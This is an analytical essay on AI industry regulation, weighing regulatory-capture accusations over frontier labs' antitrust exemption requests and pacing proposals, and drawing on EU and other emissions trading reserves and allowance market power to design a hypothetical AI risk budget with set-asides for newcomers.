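The request for an antitrust exemption fits capture theory better, because an exemption would let competitors agree to produce less. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says Amodei asked for a waiver so that frontier companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of his proposals within hours.

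Accounts differ on how much the companies asked for. The September essay, as quoted in The American Conservative, referred to a "narrow waiver" for certain kinds of safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. A conversation about how to stop a model from escaping its test environment would not obviously hurt a newcomer, but an agreement on when everyone releases new models might hurt customers as well as rivals.

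Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq. A moat here is a rule that protects established firms because rivals find it harder to meet. Lina Khan, who chaired the commission before him, said that existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argued that real safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't forbid it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

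Courts have long been wary of safety as a justification for limiting competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason not to let regulators weigh safety benefits against lost competition. Another says industries have long presented anticompetitive standards as safety measures. Most of the antitrust experts the Chamber asked opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, although many wanted the agencies to publish guidance.

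An antitrust exemption would protect the companies more than guidance would. An exemption is a law that shields some conduct from antitrust claims, while guidance explains only how an agency plans to use its own powers, so customers and state governments can still sue. Mondaq suggests the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity as a possible model. In it, the agencies told companies they could share technical information about threats, as long as they didn't share prices, output or strategic plans. Similar guidance for AI would cover a warning about a flaw in a model, but probably not an agreement to train the next model more slowly.

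The consumers' lawsuit against four of the companies challenges this second kind of conduct. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs, who use AI in Florida and California, treat the companies' public statements as an agreement. They will have to prove that the companies did agree. It would normally not be enough to show that each company slowed down on its own, even after watching the others do it.

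According to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), Altman wrote in September that companies can begin without waiting for an exemption or new laws, although OpenAI had recently asked lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would be illegal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported a slowdown provided a handful of organisations could not control it.

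A private slowdown would also do little to keep rivals out. A rival that had not joined could keep its old pace and overtake the companies that had, just as the steelmaker outside the quota takes the incumbents' profit. The September essay called regulation the most effective method of pacing because it also covers companies that won't cooperate. A cartel would want the law to cover those companies, but so would someone who thinks a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe. We therefore can't infer Amodei's motive from his support for binding rules.

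Antitrust law wouldn't stop the companies from lobbying for a risk budget either. In *Noerr* (1961), the US Supreme Court held that railways could legally campaign for laws that would hurt their competitors in trucking, even if the railways meant to destroy those competitors. So if a government set the budget, the leading companies would not need a waiver to limit their output, and they could still argue for the division of allowances that suited them best.

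### Exempting small developers

The accusation of regulatory capture came up again on the *All-In* podcast in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker said he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks repeated his accusation on the same podcast and later compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

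Replying to Baker on X, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He cited two Californian bills, SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, which exempted companies below a certain revenue or training cost. The threshold was $500 million for SB 53 and lower for SB 1047, which Anthropic had objected to. He said Anthropic also wants stricter tests for new models at the frontier than for those behind it. Its preferred form of pacing would slow the best models "while not constraining those who are catching up", which he said would hurt the leaders' business.

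This is a good answer to the claim that all regulation keeps rivals out, though Amodei overstates the exemption in SB 53. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but smaller developers of frontier models must still publish some information about those models and report serious incidents. Pacing that binds only the leaders would help followers, as the speed limit did in the earlier example.

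Anthropic's June framework is more specific about who would be exempt. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (individual calculations) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company above the computing threshold would be exempt if it had $200 million in revenue and a $600 million research budget, but covered if it had no revenue and a $1.5 billion research budget.

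The exemption therefore helps small developers most, and they are unlikely to reach the frontier anyway. A newcomer that spent as heavily as xAI did would probably come under the rules before it had many customers. It would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. If all of this cost $20 million a year, it would take 2% of a newcomer's $1 billion research budget and 0.1% of an established company's $20 billion budget. The newcomer's share would be larger, but hardly large enough to keep it out.

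Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants. Large chains find it easier to follow food-safety rules than small owners do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison works for rules that any newcomer can satisfy by spending a little more, but it would fail if the city had capped the total number of meals and allotted them all to existing restaurants.

Exempting small firms doesn't prove that a scheme is harmless. The American Conservative compares the AI proposals with a Depression-era plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who wanted trade associations to keep prices high. His plan exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees. Large firms lose little by exempting small ones that can't take much of their business, so an exemption threatens the leaders' profits only if the companies that use it can grow into serious rivals.

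### How an exemption differs from a reserve

Exempting small companies does less damage in a disclosure law than it would in a risk budget. When a disclosure law exempts a small developer, the public loses one risk report. Under a risk budget, an exempt developer would still add risk, but nobody would count it toward the total.

Suppose five incumbents hold the entire budget of 100 units from the earlier example, and ten small developers are exempt, each imposing two units of risk. The authority would record 100 units, but the true total would be 120 and would rise with every further exempt developer. With a reserve of 20 units instead, the incumbents would hold 80 and the small developers would draw the other 20. The newcomers could still enter, and the total would stay at 100.

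| | Exemption | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents' units | 100 | 80 |
| Newcomers' counted risk | 0 | 20 |
| Newcomers' uncounted risk | 20 | 0 |
| True total | 120 | 100 |

A newcomer also loses its exemption as it succeeds. Under a rule like Anthropic's, a developer with $490 million in revenue and a modest research budget needs no allowance. If its revenue reaches $510 million, it needs enough units to cover all its work, and if the budget is fully allocated, others already hold every unit. It could stop growing, split itself into smaller companies or try to buy units from the firms it has begun to threaten. The exemption would have let it enter the market, then blocked it just as it began to matter to competition. A reserve could supply the units it needs, provided the authority had kept enough for developers that outgrow the exemption.

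Exempting the smallest developers may still be sensible, since measuring the risk of a company that can't cause a catastrophe would waste effort. But the authority should then estimate the exempt companies' combined risk and subtract it from the budget before dividing the rest, which in effect creates a small reserve.

None of the companies' proposals faces this problem yet, because none sets a fixed total. Amodei's answer to Baker, exempting small companies, wouldn't work unchanged in a risk budget. Such an exemption is a reasonable way to keep a testing law from shutting out newcomers, but in a budget it would let them add risk beyond the limit.

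### How the companies have lobbied

Leading AI companies that wanted regulation mainly to keep rivals out could have backed SB 1047, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The 2024 California bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not California, should regulate these risks. Anthropic asked for changes and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, a position Amodei now describes as ambivalent. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, also opposed the bill. Musk supported it, although his company xAI was then a new entrant trying to catch up. Newsom vetoed the bill.

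Stigler's theory doesn't fit the fight over SB 1047 well. Most of the established companies opposed the bill, as did investors in their possible challengers, while the best-known latecomer supported it. The theory's defenders could reply that the bill didn't control entry, so incumbents had little reason to want it. That is a fair reply, but it means the accusation of capture should be limited to proposals that do control entry.

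The companies were more divided over SB 53, which became law in 2025. Anthropic backed it, and The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture* traces Sacks's accusation to that support. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had already joined a federal or European scheme. Maloney and McCormick would expect a split like this. Anthropic was already publishing much of what the law required, so complying probably cost it less than companies that published little. If so, the law gave Anthropic an advantage mainly over other large developers, because the heaviest duties fell on large developers.

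New York's RAISE Act, another transparency law, produced a similar division. The Decoder lists it and Illinois's SB 315 among the bills that Anthropic supported. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, but OpenAI welcomed the version that became law. A company, its executives and its investors can evidently take different positions on the same bill, which makes it harder to infer a single motive from those positions.

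The latest criticism of Anthropic's lobbying is that the company wants too few limits, rather than limits that keep rivals out. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which works on AI law and policy, praised Amodei's November essay but said the company had supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams (2026) describes the bill as an industry draft from October that would override some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Bullock concludes that Anthropic wants to race ahead with as little oversight as possible.

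Sacks thinks Anthropic uses strict rules against its rivals, while Bullock thinks it tries to avoid being bound by them. A company could do both at different times, but the October bill is hard to explain as an attempt to keep rivals out, because weak federal rules that override state laws would also reduce the burden on newcomers. If Bullock's account is right, the bill suggests that Anthropic wanted more freedom for itself. That would be worrying for safety, but it wouldn't be evidence that Anthropic was shutting out competitors.

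Amodei's November essay differs from the October bill. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. thezvi agrees with both points but doubts that the required tests and risk reports would constrain companies much, because a carefully written submission could satisfy the letter of the law.

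Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, fear a different kind of capture. In an essay that Common Dreams reports, they argue that regulators can't yet reliably judge how dangerous a model will be, so companies might carry on as before with official approval. Under a risk budget, if regulators accepted incumbents' low estimates of their own risk, each incumbent could fit more dangerous work into its allowance, and the incumbents would still hold every unit, leaving none for newcomers.

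### What would reveal the motive

A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors, which a firm interested only in keeping rivals out would not do. Anthropic has delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next generation, Mynavi News reports. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

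These delays are better evidence than essays, but they may have hurt the companies less than it appears. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so caution brings some commercial benefit. Diario TI reports that he presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. If Anthropic lost its lead because of a delay and kept the delay in place anyway, that would be much harder to explain as self-interest.

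Share prices offer another test, similar to the one Maloney and McCormick used. If investors expect a limit to keep rivals out, shares in leading developers should rise when the limit becomes more likely, and shares in their challengers should fall. But news about AI usually comes with other news that could also move prices. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on the day of Amodei's second essay, but Mynavi News attributes this to a passage about Anthropic replacing outside software with its own. A researcher would need a more isolated event, such as an unexpected vote on a bill, and more publicly traded AI developers.

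The consumers' lawsuit could produce more direct evidence, because the plaintiffs can demand internal documents if the companies fail to get it dismissed. Sacks's case would be stronger if a memo estimated how many competitors a proposed limit would exclude, and Amodei's would be stronger if records showed executives accepting a loss of market share for safety. Either document might reflect only one person's view, particularly in companies whose staff disagree about how dangerous AI is.

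Asking companies how a budget should be designed would probably reveal more about their motives than asking whether they support one. Almost any firm would rather have 20 units than 18, so an incumbent that argues against a reserve may still care about safety. A better test would be for the authority to propose the same total limit but charge full market value for every allowance and reserve some for newcomers. The public would get the same protection, while incumbents would lose most of the profit that Buchanan and Tullock describe. A company that backed the limit only when its own allowances were free would be hard to distinguish from one that wanted to keep rivals out.

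## How do emissions trading systems set aside free allowances for new plants?

An authority that wanted to reserve risk allowances for newcomers could copy the European Union's emissions trading system, which has set allowances aside for new plants since it opened in 2005. A plant must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits.

The EU's reserve allocates free allowances by plant rather than by company, so an established steelmaker can claim them for its next steelworks. A plant that gets none can buy allowances in a large market, so the reserve makes entry cheaper but isn't necessary for it. In an AI risk budget with few sellers, new developers might be unable to enter without allowances from a reserve.

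### The EU's reserves since 2005

The EU has changed the reserve's design twice. The table shows these changes across successive versions of the EU's emissions trading directive and allocation rules. A benchmark is the number of allowances a plant receives for each unit of output. The market stability reserve is a separate store of surplus allowances that the EU uses to steady the market.

| | 2005–2012 | 2013–2020 | 2021–2030 |
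|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reserves | One per country | One for the whole EU | One for the whole EU |
| Size | Each government's choice | 5% of the cap, about 780 million allowances | 331.3 million at the start |
| Who is a new entrant | A plant with a new or updated permit after its government submitted its allocation plan | A plant with a first permit after 30 June 2011, or a large expansion | A plant with a first permit after the cut-off for the current five-year list |
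| Usual award | Benchmark × forecast activity | Benchmark × capacity × a standard rate of use | Benchmark × output in the first full calendar year |
| Closed plants | Most lose future allowances | Lose future allowances | Lose future allowances, which return to the reserve |
| Unused allowances | Sold or cancelled, depending on the country | Moved to the market stability reserve | Up to 200 million return to the market stability reserve after 2030 |

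At first, EU law only required governments to explain how new plants would get allowances. *The Ten-Year Rule* (Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues, 2005) compared the first national plans and found that all 25 governments chose to give new plants some allowances for free. Most governments handed them out first come, first served, and the later EU-wide reserve did the same.

The national formulas looked alike but gave different results. Denmark and Finland have closely connected power systems, yet they assumed different running hours for the same kind of plant. Sweden and Poland relied on forecasts for each plant. Owners had a reason to exaggerate these forecasts, because under EU rules governments couldn't correct an award later in the same period. Governments also had a reason to be generous, since a new plant brings jobs and taxes to its host country. Åhman and colleagues called this a prisoner's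 dilemma, in which each country gains by offering more than its neighbours but all would do better under a common rule.

The EU-wide reserve that replaced the national ones in 2013 removed most of that competition. New power stations also stopped receiving free allowances for the electricity they produce and had to buy them instead. Power companies can usually pass carbon costs on to their customers, whereas a steelmaker may lose business to foreign rivals that pay no carbon price. Since 2013, the reserve's main purpose has been to keep industry in Europe.

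The current reserve bases awards on measured production. Suppose a new kiln makes 1 million tonnes of cement clinker in its first full calendar year. The benchmark for 2021–2025 was 0.693 allowances per tonne, so the operator would receive 693,000 allowances a year, before a small annual reduction. If the kiln emits 800,000 tonnes of CO2, the operator must buy the other 107,000 allowances. The European Commission's *The functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025) values free allowances at €70 each. At that price, the free allowances are worth about €48.5 million a year and the purchased ones cost about €7.5 million.

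The benchmark favours clean plants. The EU bases each benchmark on the average emissions of the cleanest 10% of plants making a product, according to López Hernández's European Parliament briefing, *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*. A kiln that emitted only 650,000 tonnes would receive the same 693,000 allowances and could sell the spare 43,000.

The award then changes with production. If the kiln's output over two years averages 800,000 tonnes, 20% below its starting level, its award falls to 554,400 allowances. If output rises by more than 15%, the award increases. New plants compete for the reserve with existing plants that are expanding. In cement, steel and a few other industries, the EU is phasing out these awards by 2034 and replacing them with a carbon charge on imports.

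A plant counts as a new entrant only until governments next update their list of established plants, which they do every five years. Plants that entered during the previous period then join the list and receive their allowances from the general supply for industry, which leaves the reserve free for later arrivals.

For 18 months, the cut-off dates for these lists left some plants outside both the EU's definition of a new entrant and its definition of an established plant. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would close this gap. An AI authority could avoid a similar gap by using a single date for both definitions.

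### Reserves in the United States, Britain and South Korea

American schemes have been less generous to new plants. In the sulphur dioxide programme that began in 1995, most new power stations had to buy their allowances, with a small annual auction as a safeguard. Programmes for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, did set aside some allowances for new plants. A 1998 federal model rule reserved 5% of each state's allowances for new sources from 2003 to 2005 and 2% after that, although states could choose another method.

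Under the model rule, the regulator corrected overestimates after each summer season by taking back any allowances that a new plant's actual operation hadn't justified, a method the EU's rules then forbade. Any allowances left in the set-aside went to existing plants.

A later federal programme, the Clean Air Interstate Rule of 2005, divided the set-aside in proportion to each new plant's request when requests exceeded the supply. That is fairer than rewarding whoever applies first, but it suits power stations better than AI developers. If two developers each need 10 units of risk and the reserve holds 10, each would get five. A power station can buy the rest, but if the risk budget is already fully allocated, a developer might have too few units to run its project at all. Serving developers in the order they apply would let one start, but it would also encourage both to apply before their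 plans and safeguards were ready.

Britain largely copied the EU's design when it started its own scheme in 2021, and it initially used the EU's benchmarks. New plants and existing ones that expand draw on a national reserve.

For 2015–2017, South Korea reserved about 89 million of its roughly 1.69 billion allowances for new entrants and other purposes. About 14 million were for stabilising the market and 41 million for firms that had cut emissions early. The remaining 33 million or so, 2% of all allowances, were for new entrants and other adjustments, so new entrants had no guaranteed amount of their own.

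### How free allowances encourage extra plants

Economists have objected that giving free allowances to both new and established plants is not neutral, because the allowances affect their decisions differently. An established plant that keeps its allowances whatever it does has no reason to change its output because of them. A newcomer receives its allowances only if it builds, so they give it an added reason to build.

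Ellerman (2006), in *New Entrant and Closure Provisions*, a paper that the *Energy Journal* published in 2008, set this out in a model of a profit-maximising firm. In simplified form, for each unit of output:

price needed to justify building = running cost + emissions cost + capital cost − value of free entry allowances

Without free entry allowances, the last term disappears, and a firm builds only if it expects customers to cover the full cost. Free allowances lead firms to build at a lower expected price, so they build too many plants.

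The subsidy could be large. Denmark's first plan gave a new power station 1,710 allowances a year for each megawatt of capacity, on the assumption that an efficient gas plant emits 0.342 tonnes per megawatt-hour and runs 5,000 hours a year. At €20 an allowance, that was worth €34,200. Ellerman assumed a building cost of €600,000 per megawatt and a yearly charge of 15% for interest and depreciation. That comes to €90,000 a year, of which the allowances covered 38%. Ellerman's own estimate of the yearly charge was €75,000, which doesn't match those assumptions and would raise the share to almost half.

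Free allowances distort the decision to build a new plant, but they still leave the plant with a reason to cut pollution. Once the government has fixed the number of allowances the plant receives, each extra tonne it emits uses one that it could have sold.

Extra plants don't necessarily raise the price of allowances. A new gas plant may replace an old coal plant and reduce demand for allowances, whereas a new factory that takes business from a foreign rival increases demand. Total emissions stay within the cap in either case. The model assumes competitive markets and leaves open whether investors would foresee the glut and build less. It shows the direction of the effect but doesn't measure how many unnecessary plants Europe built.

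There is still an argument for giving free allowances to new plants. Åhman and colleagues point out that free allowances are a financial asset for established firms, which can then borrow more cheaply than newcomers. Giving newcomers free allowances offsets some of that advantage, as well as part of the subsidy that established plants receive under rules that take away the allowances of any plant that closes.

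### How forfeiture keeps old plants open

An owner who would lose valuable allowances by closing a plant has a reason to keep it open, even though it seems fair to take allowances from a plant that no longer pollutes.

Åhman and colleagues compared four power stations using average American costs converted to euros and an allowance price of €18. The second column below includes the full cost of emissions. The third subtracts the value of the free allowances that the owner would lose by closing an old plant or gain by opening a new one.

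| Power station | Cost per megawatt-hour | Cost as the owner sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing coal | €48 | €28 |
| Existing gas | €42 | €32 |
| New gas | €46 | €39 |
| New wind | €41 | €41 |

The rules make coal, the most expensive option, the cheapest. Wind would be best for society, but it receives no allowances because the formula is based on each fuel's expected emissions, and wind has none. Giving the wind farm the same award as the new gas plant would cut its cost to €34, still above coal's €28. To remove the bias, the government would have to give a new plant as many allowances per megawatt-hour as it takes from a plant that closes. The figures assume that power companies pass the whole carbon cost on to customers, and the subsidy would be smaller if they couldn't.

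Ellerman showed that making plants forfeit their free allowances when they close can even keep open a plant that would have closed without a carbon limit. Suppose a plant received 100,000 allowances when it was busy and now emits only 50,000 tonnes. It can sell the 50,000 allowances it doesn't need if it stays open, but it loses all 100,000 if it closes.

Governments tried to prevent this by reducing the allowances of plants that were barely operating. Germany's first plan cut a plant's allowances in proportion once its emissions fell below 60% of their earlier level. This could discourage plants from polluting less, because a plant that switched from coal to wood could lose allowances.

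From 2013 the EU halved a plant's allowances if its production fell below half of its earlier level. Some cement makers responded by producing more. *EU ETS, Free Allocations, and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) studied 246 clinker plants and estimated that the rule led to 5.8 million tonnes of extra clinker in 2012, about 5% of EU output. This evidence is stronger than the models because it is based on how plants behaved.

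The EU has since replaced that steep drop with smaller steps. Allowances change once production has moved by 15%, and then again at intervals of 5%. This gives a plant near a threshold less reason to produce slightly more, but it makes more work for regulators. According to the European Commission, plants submitted over 3,900 applications a year in 2021–2024, around three times as many as before.

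Sweden and the Netherlands let owners keep a closed plant's allowances until the end of the trading period. Åhman and colleagues proposed a longer delay, the ten-year rule. Each plant's allowances would depend on what it did ten years earlier, so a plant that closed would keep receiving them for a decade. For its first ten years, a new plant would get allowances based on its capacity, and then it would follow the same rule as other plants. At a 10% discount rate, the delay would make the incentive to keep an old plant running about 60% weaker.

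### Which reserves ran out

Some national reserves were too small. Italy's reserve for 2008–2012 ran out, and a 2010 decree promised to use the proceeds of later auctions to compensate the new plants that had missed their free allowances. This worked because those plants had been able to buy allowances in the meantime. An AI developer that couldn't find any units for sale would lose its chance to compete, and money would not easily make up for that.

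The reserve for 2013–2020, by contrast, was larger than needed. After the EU took out 300 million allowances for another purpose, about 480 million remained, and new plants and expansions claimed well under half of them. Industry was growing slowly after the financial crisis, and new power stations no longer qualified for free allowances for the electricity they generated.

The law originally required governments to auction whatever was left in the new-entrant reserve. In 2015 the EU changed the law to send these allowances to the market stability reserve instead, because the market already had far too many. In 2018 it decided to move 200 million from there to the next new-entrant reserve. That reserve, the present one, began with 331.3 million allowances, made up of the 200 million and other unallocated allowances.

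That reserve has probably grown. The European Commission reports that falling production reduced free allowances for 2021–2025 by a net 171.5 million, even after awards to new and expanding plants. If all of those allowances returned to the reserve, it would have held about 503 million by the end of 2025. The pandemic and the energy crisis had cut production at established plants, and the allowances they lost went into a reserve for newcomers that few plants were using.

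### How governments spend unused reserves

People find other uses for a large unused reserve. The 300 million allowances missing from the 2013–2020 reserve paid for NER300, a programme named after the new entrants' reserve. The programme was meant to fund new renewable energy and up to 12 projects that capture carbon dioxide and store it underground.

The European Investment Bank sold the allowances for about €2.1 billion, or around €7 each. The money went to 38 renewable projects and one carbon capture project, White Rose in northern England, which was never built after the British government withdrew its support. The diversion didn't hurt new plants, since they left much of the remaining reserve unclaimed, but nobody could have known that when the EU decided on it.

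The Commission now wants to use the present reserve in a similar way. Its July 2026 proposal includes an Investment Booster of 400 million allowances to help energy-intensive industries reduce their emissions. The Commission estimates the booster's value at €30 billion, or €75 per allowance. Companies would receive a premium fixed in advance, on a first-come, first-served basis, with guaranteed access for lower-income countries.

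The Booster's allowances would come from the new-entrant reserve and from a buffer of free allowances, as Energy Connects' *EU Designs €30 Billion Carbon Market Tool to Avoid Permit Deluge* reported before the proposal came out. The buffer, which equals 3% of all allowances, is meant to protect existing plants from an across-the-board cut when industry is entitled to more free allowances than the law permits. The Booster's purpose does not favour new companies, and established ones have most of the plants that need converting, so allowances set aside for newcomers could end up paying mainly for incumbents' investments.

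There is a good argument for this, since unused allowances have little value and converting a steelworks to hydrogen may do more for the climate than building another factory. But putting the allowances on the market increases the supply. An analyst quoted by S&P Global expects the Booster to add about 100 million allowances a year, which would lower her price forecasts from 2028. The Parliament and national governments still have to approve the plan, and they hope to agree on it in early 2027.

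A similar diversion under a risk budget would raise the chance of a disaster. Suppose the five incumbents in the earlier example hold 18 units each and nobody has claimed the 10 in reserve. Together, the incumbents may impose at most 90 units of risk. If the authority sells them the reserve to pay for safety research, the limit rises to 100 and nothing is left for the next newcomer. The research would have to reduce actual risk by more than 10 units to make up for the sale. An authority that wanted to keep the reserve for newcomers could have the law require it to cancel unclaimed units, so that no official would be tempted to sell them.

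### What an AI authority could copy

The EU carries unclaimed allowances from one period to the next. This suits carbon dioxide, because a tonne does roughly the same damage whether a plant emits it this year or next, but it would not suit a limit on yearly risk. If an authority added 10 unused units from this year to next year's 100, that year's risk could reach 110 units, above the level the authority had called acceptable. Unclaimed units should expire at the end of each year, and the authority should create a new reserve for the next year.

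Moving newcomers onto the main list is worth copying. Suppose the sixth developer in the earlier example has taken all 10 reserved units. If the authority reviewed the shares every few years and treated that developer as established from then on, it could reduce each of the five incumbents from 18 units to 16, leave the sixth with its 10 and refill the reserve:

5 × 16 + 10 + 10 = 100

The incumbents would lose two units each, but they would know from the first day that a review was coming. A reserve therefore only postpones the conflict over taking units from them. Each further entrant would require another cut unless safer methods had reduced the number of units everyone needed.

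The evidence on forfeiture suggests that those cuts, if badly designed, could discourage developers from reducing risk. A developer that would lose its units by stopping may keep a risky project running to hold on to them. If the authority resets each share to match the developer's latest measured risk, a developer that improves its safeguards to cut its risk from 18 units to 12 will lose six units at the next review. That repeats the mistake in Germany's first plan. The same cut for every incumbent, whatever its own risk, would avoid this.

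The ten-year rule would be too slow for AI. xAI caught up with OpenAI in about two years, so a developer that stopped work could hold units for a decade while several generations of newcomers went without. A two-year delay would free the units sooner and, at the same 10% discount rate, would weaken the incentive to keep working by only about 17%.

Free risk allowances could also attract developers that mainly want something to sell. A company might start a nominal project, claim 10 units and sell them to an incumbent. The authority could prevent this by forbidding the sale of reserved units, but newcomers would then gain nothing by using fewer. It could instead pay newcomers for units they return, at a rate too low for anyone to start a project just to collect the payment.

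The EU's formula is the hardest part to transfer to AI. Regulators can count tonnes of clinker and compare a new kiln with hundreds of others, but they have no similar unit of AI output and no record of how much catastrophic risk the safest 10% of developers impose per unit. Giving each newcomer the allowances it expects to need would be easier, but a developer with a dangerous plan would then receive more than one with a safe plan, the same error that left the wind farm with nothing. Until there is a credible benchmark, giving equal awards to newcomers that offer a similar service would at least reward the safer ones.

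## Could newcomers simply buy allowances from established firms?

A developer that arrives after the authority has handed out every allowance could still offer to buy some. If incumbents will sell at a fair price, newcomers don't need a reserve. The European Commission took roughly this view of carbon allowances in 2006, although every member state set up a reserve of free allowances for new plants. The Commission thought that making new plants buy their allowances was consistent with equal treatment, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Impact of CO2 quota allocation to new entrants in the electricity market*.

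### Why the first owner might not matter

A firm that uses an allowance gives up the money it could have made by selling it, even if the authority gave it the allowance for free. Suppose allowances sell for $5 million each. An incumbent has a project that needs 10 allowances and would earn $40 million, while a newcomer has one that needs 10 and would earn $70 million. The incumbent does better to sell its allowances for $50 million than to go ahead with its project. The newcomer pays $50 million, earns $70 million and gains $20 million. If the authority had given the allowances to the newcomer instead, the newcomer would have kept them, and the same project would have gone ahead.

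Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, proved a general version of this for pollution. Each firm cuts its emissions until the next cut would cost more than a licence. Every firm that trades therefore ends up with the same marginal cost, meaning the cost of its last tonne of cuts:

marginal cost of firm 1 = marginal cost of firm 2 = price of a licence

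The initial allocation doesn't appear in this condition, so it doesn't affect the total cost of the cuts or who pollutes. But it does affect who ends up richer. In the example above, the newcomer pays the incumbent $50 million for allowances the incumbent received free.

Hahn and Stavins (2012), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property. It lets a legislature hand out allowances to win support for a scheme without raising the scheme's cost or weakening its cap.

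The property depends on several assumptions. No firm can be large enough to influence the price, and every firm must sell to whoever pays most, even a competitor. Trading must be cheap, and newcomers must be able to borrow on the same terms as incumbents. A unit must do the same harm whoever uses it. A firm's free allocation also can't depend on what it does later, which rules out the EU's practice of giving allowances to new plants and taking them from plants that close.

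Hahn and Stavins compared the theory with actual trading schemes and found support for the property in some but not all of them. Whether a risk budget would have this property depends on how closely the market for risk allowances fits these assumptions, most of which look doubtful.

### When sellers can influence the price

Hahn (1982), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, showed that when one firm is large enough to influence the price of allowances, it sells fewer of its spare allowances than it would in a competitive market, because each extra sale lowers the price it gets for all the others.

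Suppose one incumbent holds the whole risk budget and several newcomers want to buy. Newcomers will pay $30 million for the first unit and $1 million less for each one after that. The incumbent gives up its least useful units first, so the first costs it almost nothing and each further unit costs it $1 million more. If it sells X units, it maximises its profit when the revenue from one more sale equals the cost of giving up one more unit:

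30 − 2X = X, so X = 10

In a competitive market, sales would continue until the price itself equalled that cost, so 30 − X = X and X = 15. The table also includes a case where five equal incumbents share the same units and each decides separately how many to sell.

| Sellers | Units sold | Price per unit | Gains from trade lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive market | 15 | $15 million | 0 |
| Five incumbents acting separately | 13.6 | $16.4 million | Under 1% |
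| One incumbent, or five acting together | 10 | $20 million | 11% |

Five separate sellers come close to the competitive result. A single seller wastes only 11% of the possible gains from trade, but newcomers get a third fewer units and their share of the gains falls by more than half.

Hahn (1981) simulated a market for sulphur permits in Los Angeles in which an electric utility was the only buyer and deliberately bought too few, to keep the price down. The total cost of cutting pollution rose by between zero and 10%, depending on his assumptions about fuel supplies and air quality targets. An increase of that size may be tolerable in a pollution scheme, but it is little guide to how many newcomers would get in, and the purpose of a reserve is to let them in.

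Hahn's theory also supports a reserve. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, explains that the large firm loses its power over the price if its initial allocation exactly matches what it would use under competition, because it then has no reason to trade. In the example, if the authority had given newcomers 15 of the incumbent's units from the start, the incumbent would have had none to sell at an inflated price. Montero adds that regulators rarely know enough about firms' costs to calculate the right number, and that politics would make it hard to keep adjusting the shares. Still, even with a reserve of 10, newcomers would buy only the last few units from the incumbent.

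If holders could save allowances from year to year, a large seller would have more control over the price. In a numerical example, Montero gives one firm the entire stock of storable permits, and the firm sells them so slowly that the initial price is 55% above the competitive level. Risk allowances that expire each year would prevent such stockpiling, but an incumbent could still leave its allowances unused.

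### When the buyer is a rival

An incumbent may refuse a good price for its allowances because the buyer would take its customers. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) extended Hahn's model to cover this. A large firm may sell fewer permits than Hahn expected, or buy more, to raise its competitors' costs and so raise the price of the product they all sell.

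Montero doubts that the motive to hoard permits changes trading much. A dominant firm that wants a higher product price will also cut its own output, which leaves it with spare permits and a reason to sell them. In his example, a large firm and a group of small rivals have identical costs. The large firm's reason to sell and the small firms' greater demand for permits exactly offset the motive to hoard, so the large firm trades the same number of permits as it would without power over the product market. He accepts that the exact balance comes from the numbers he chose.

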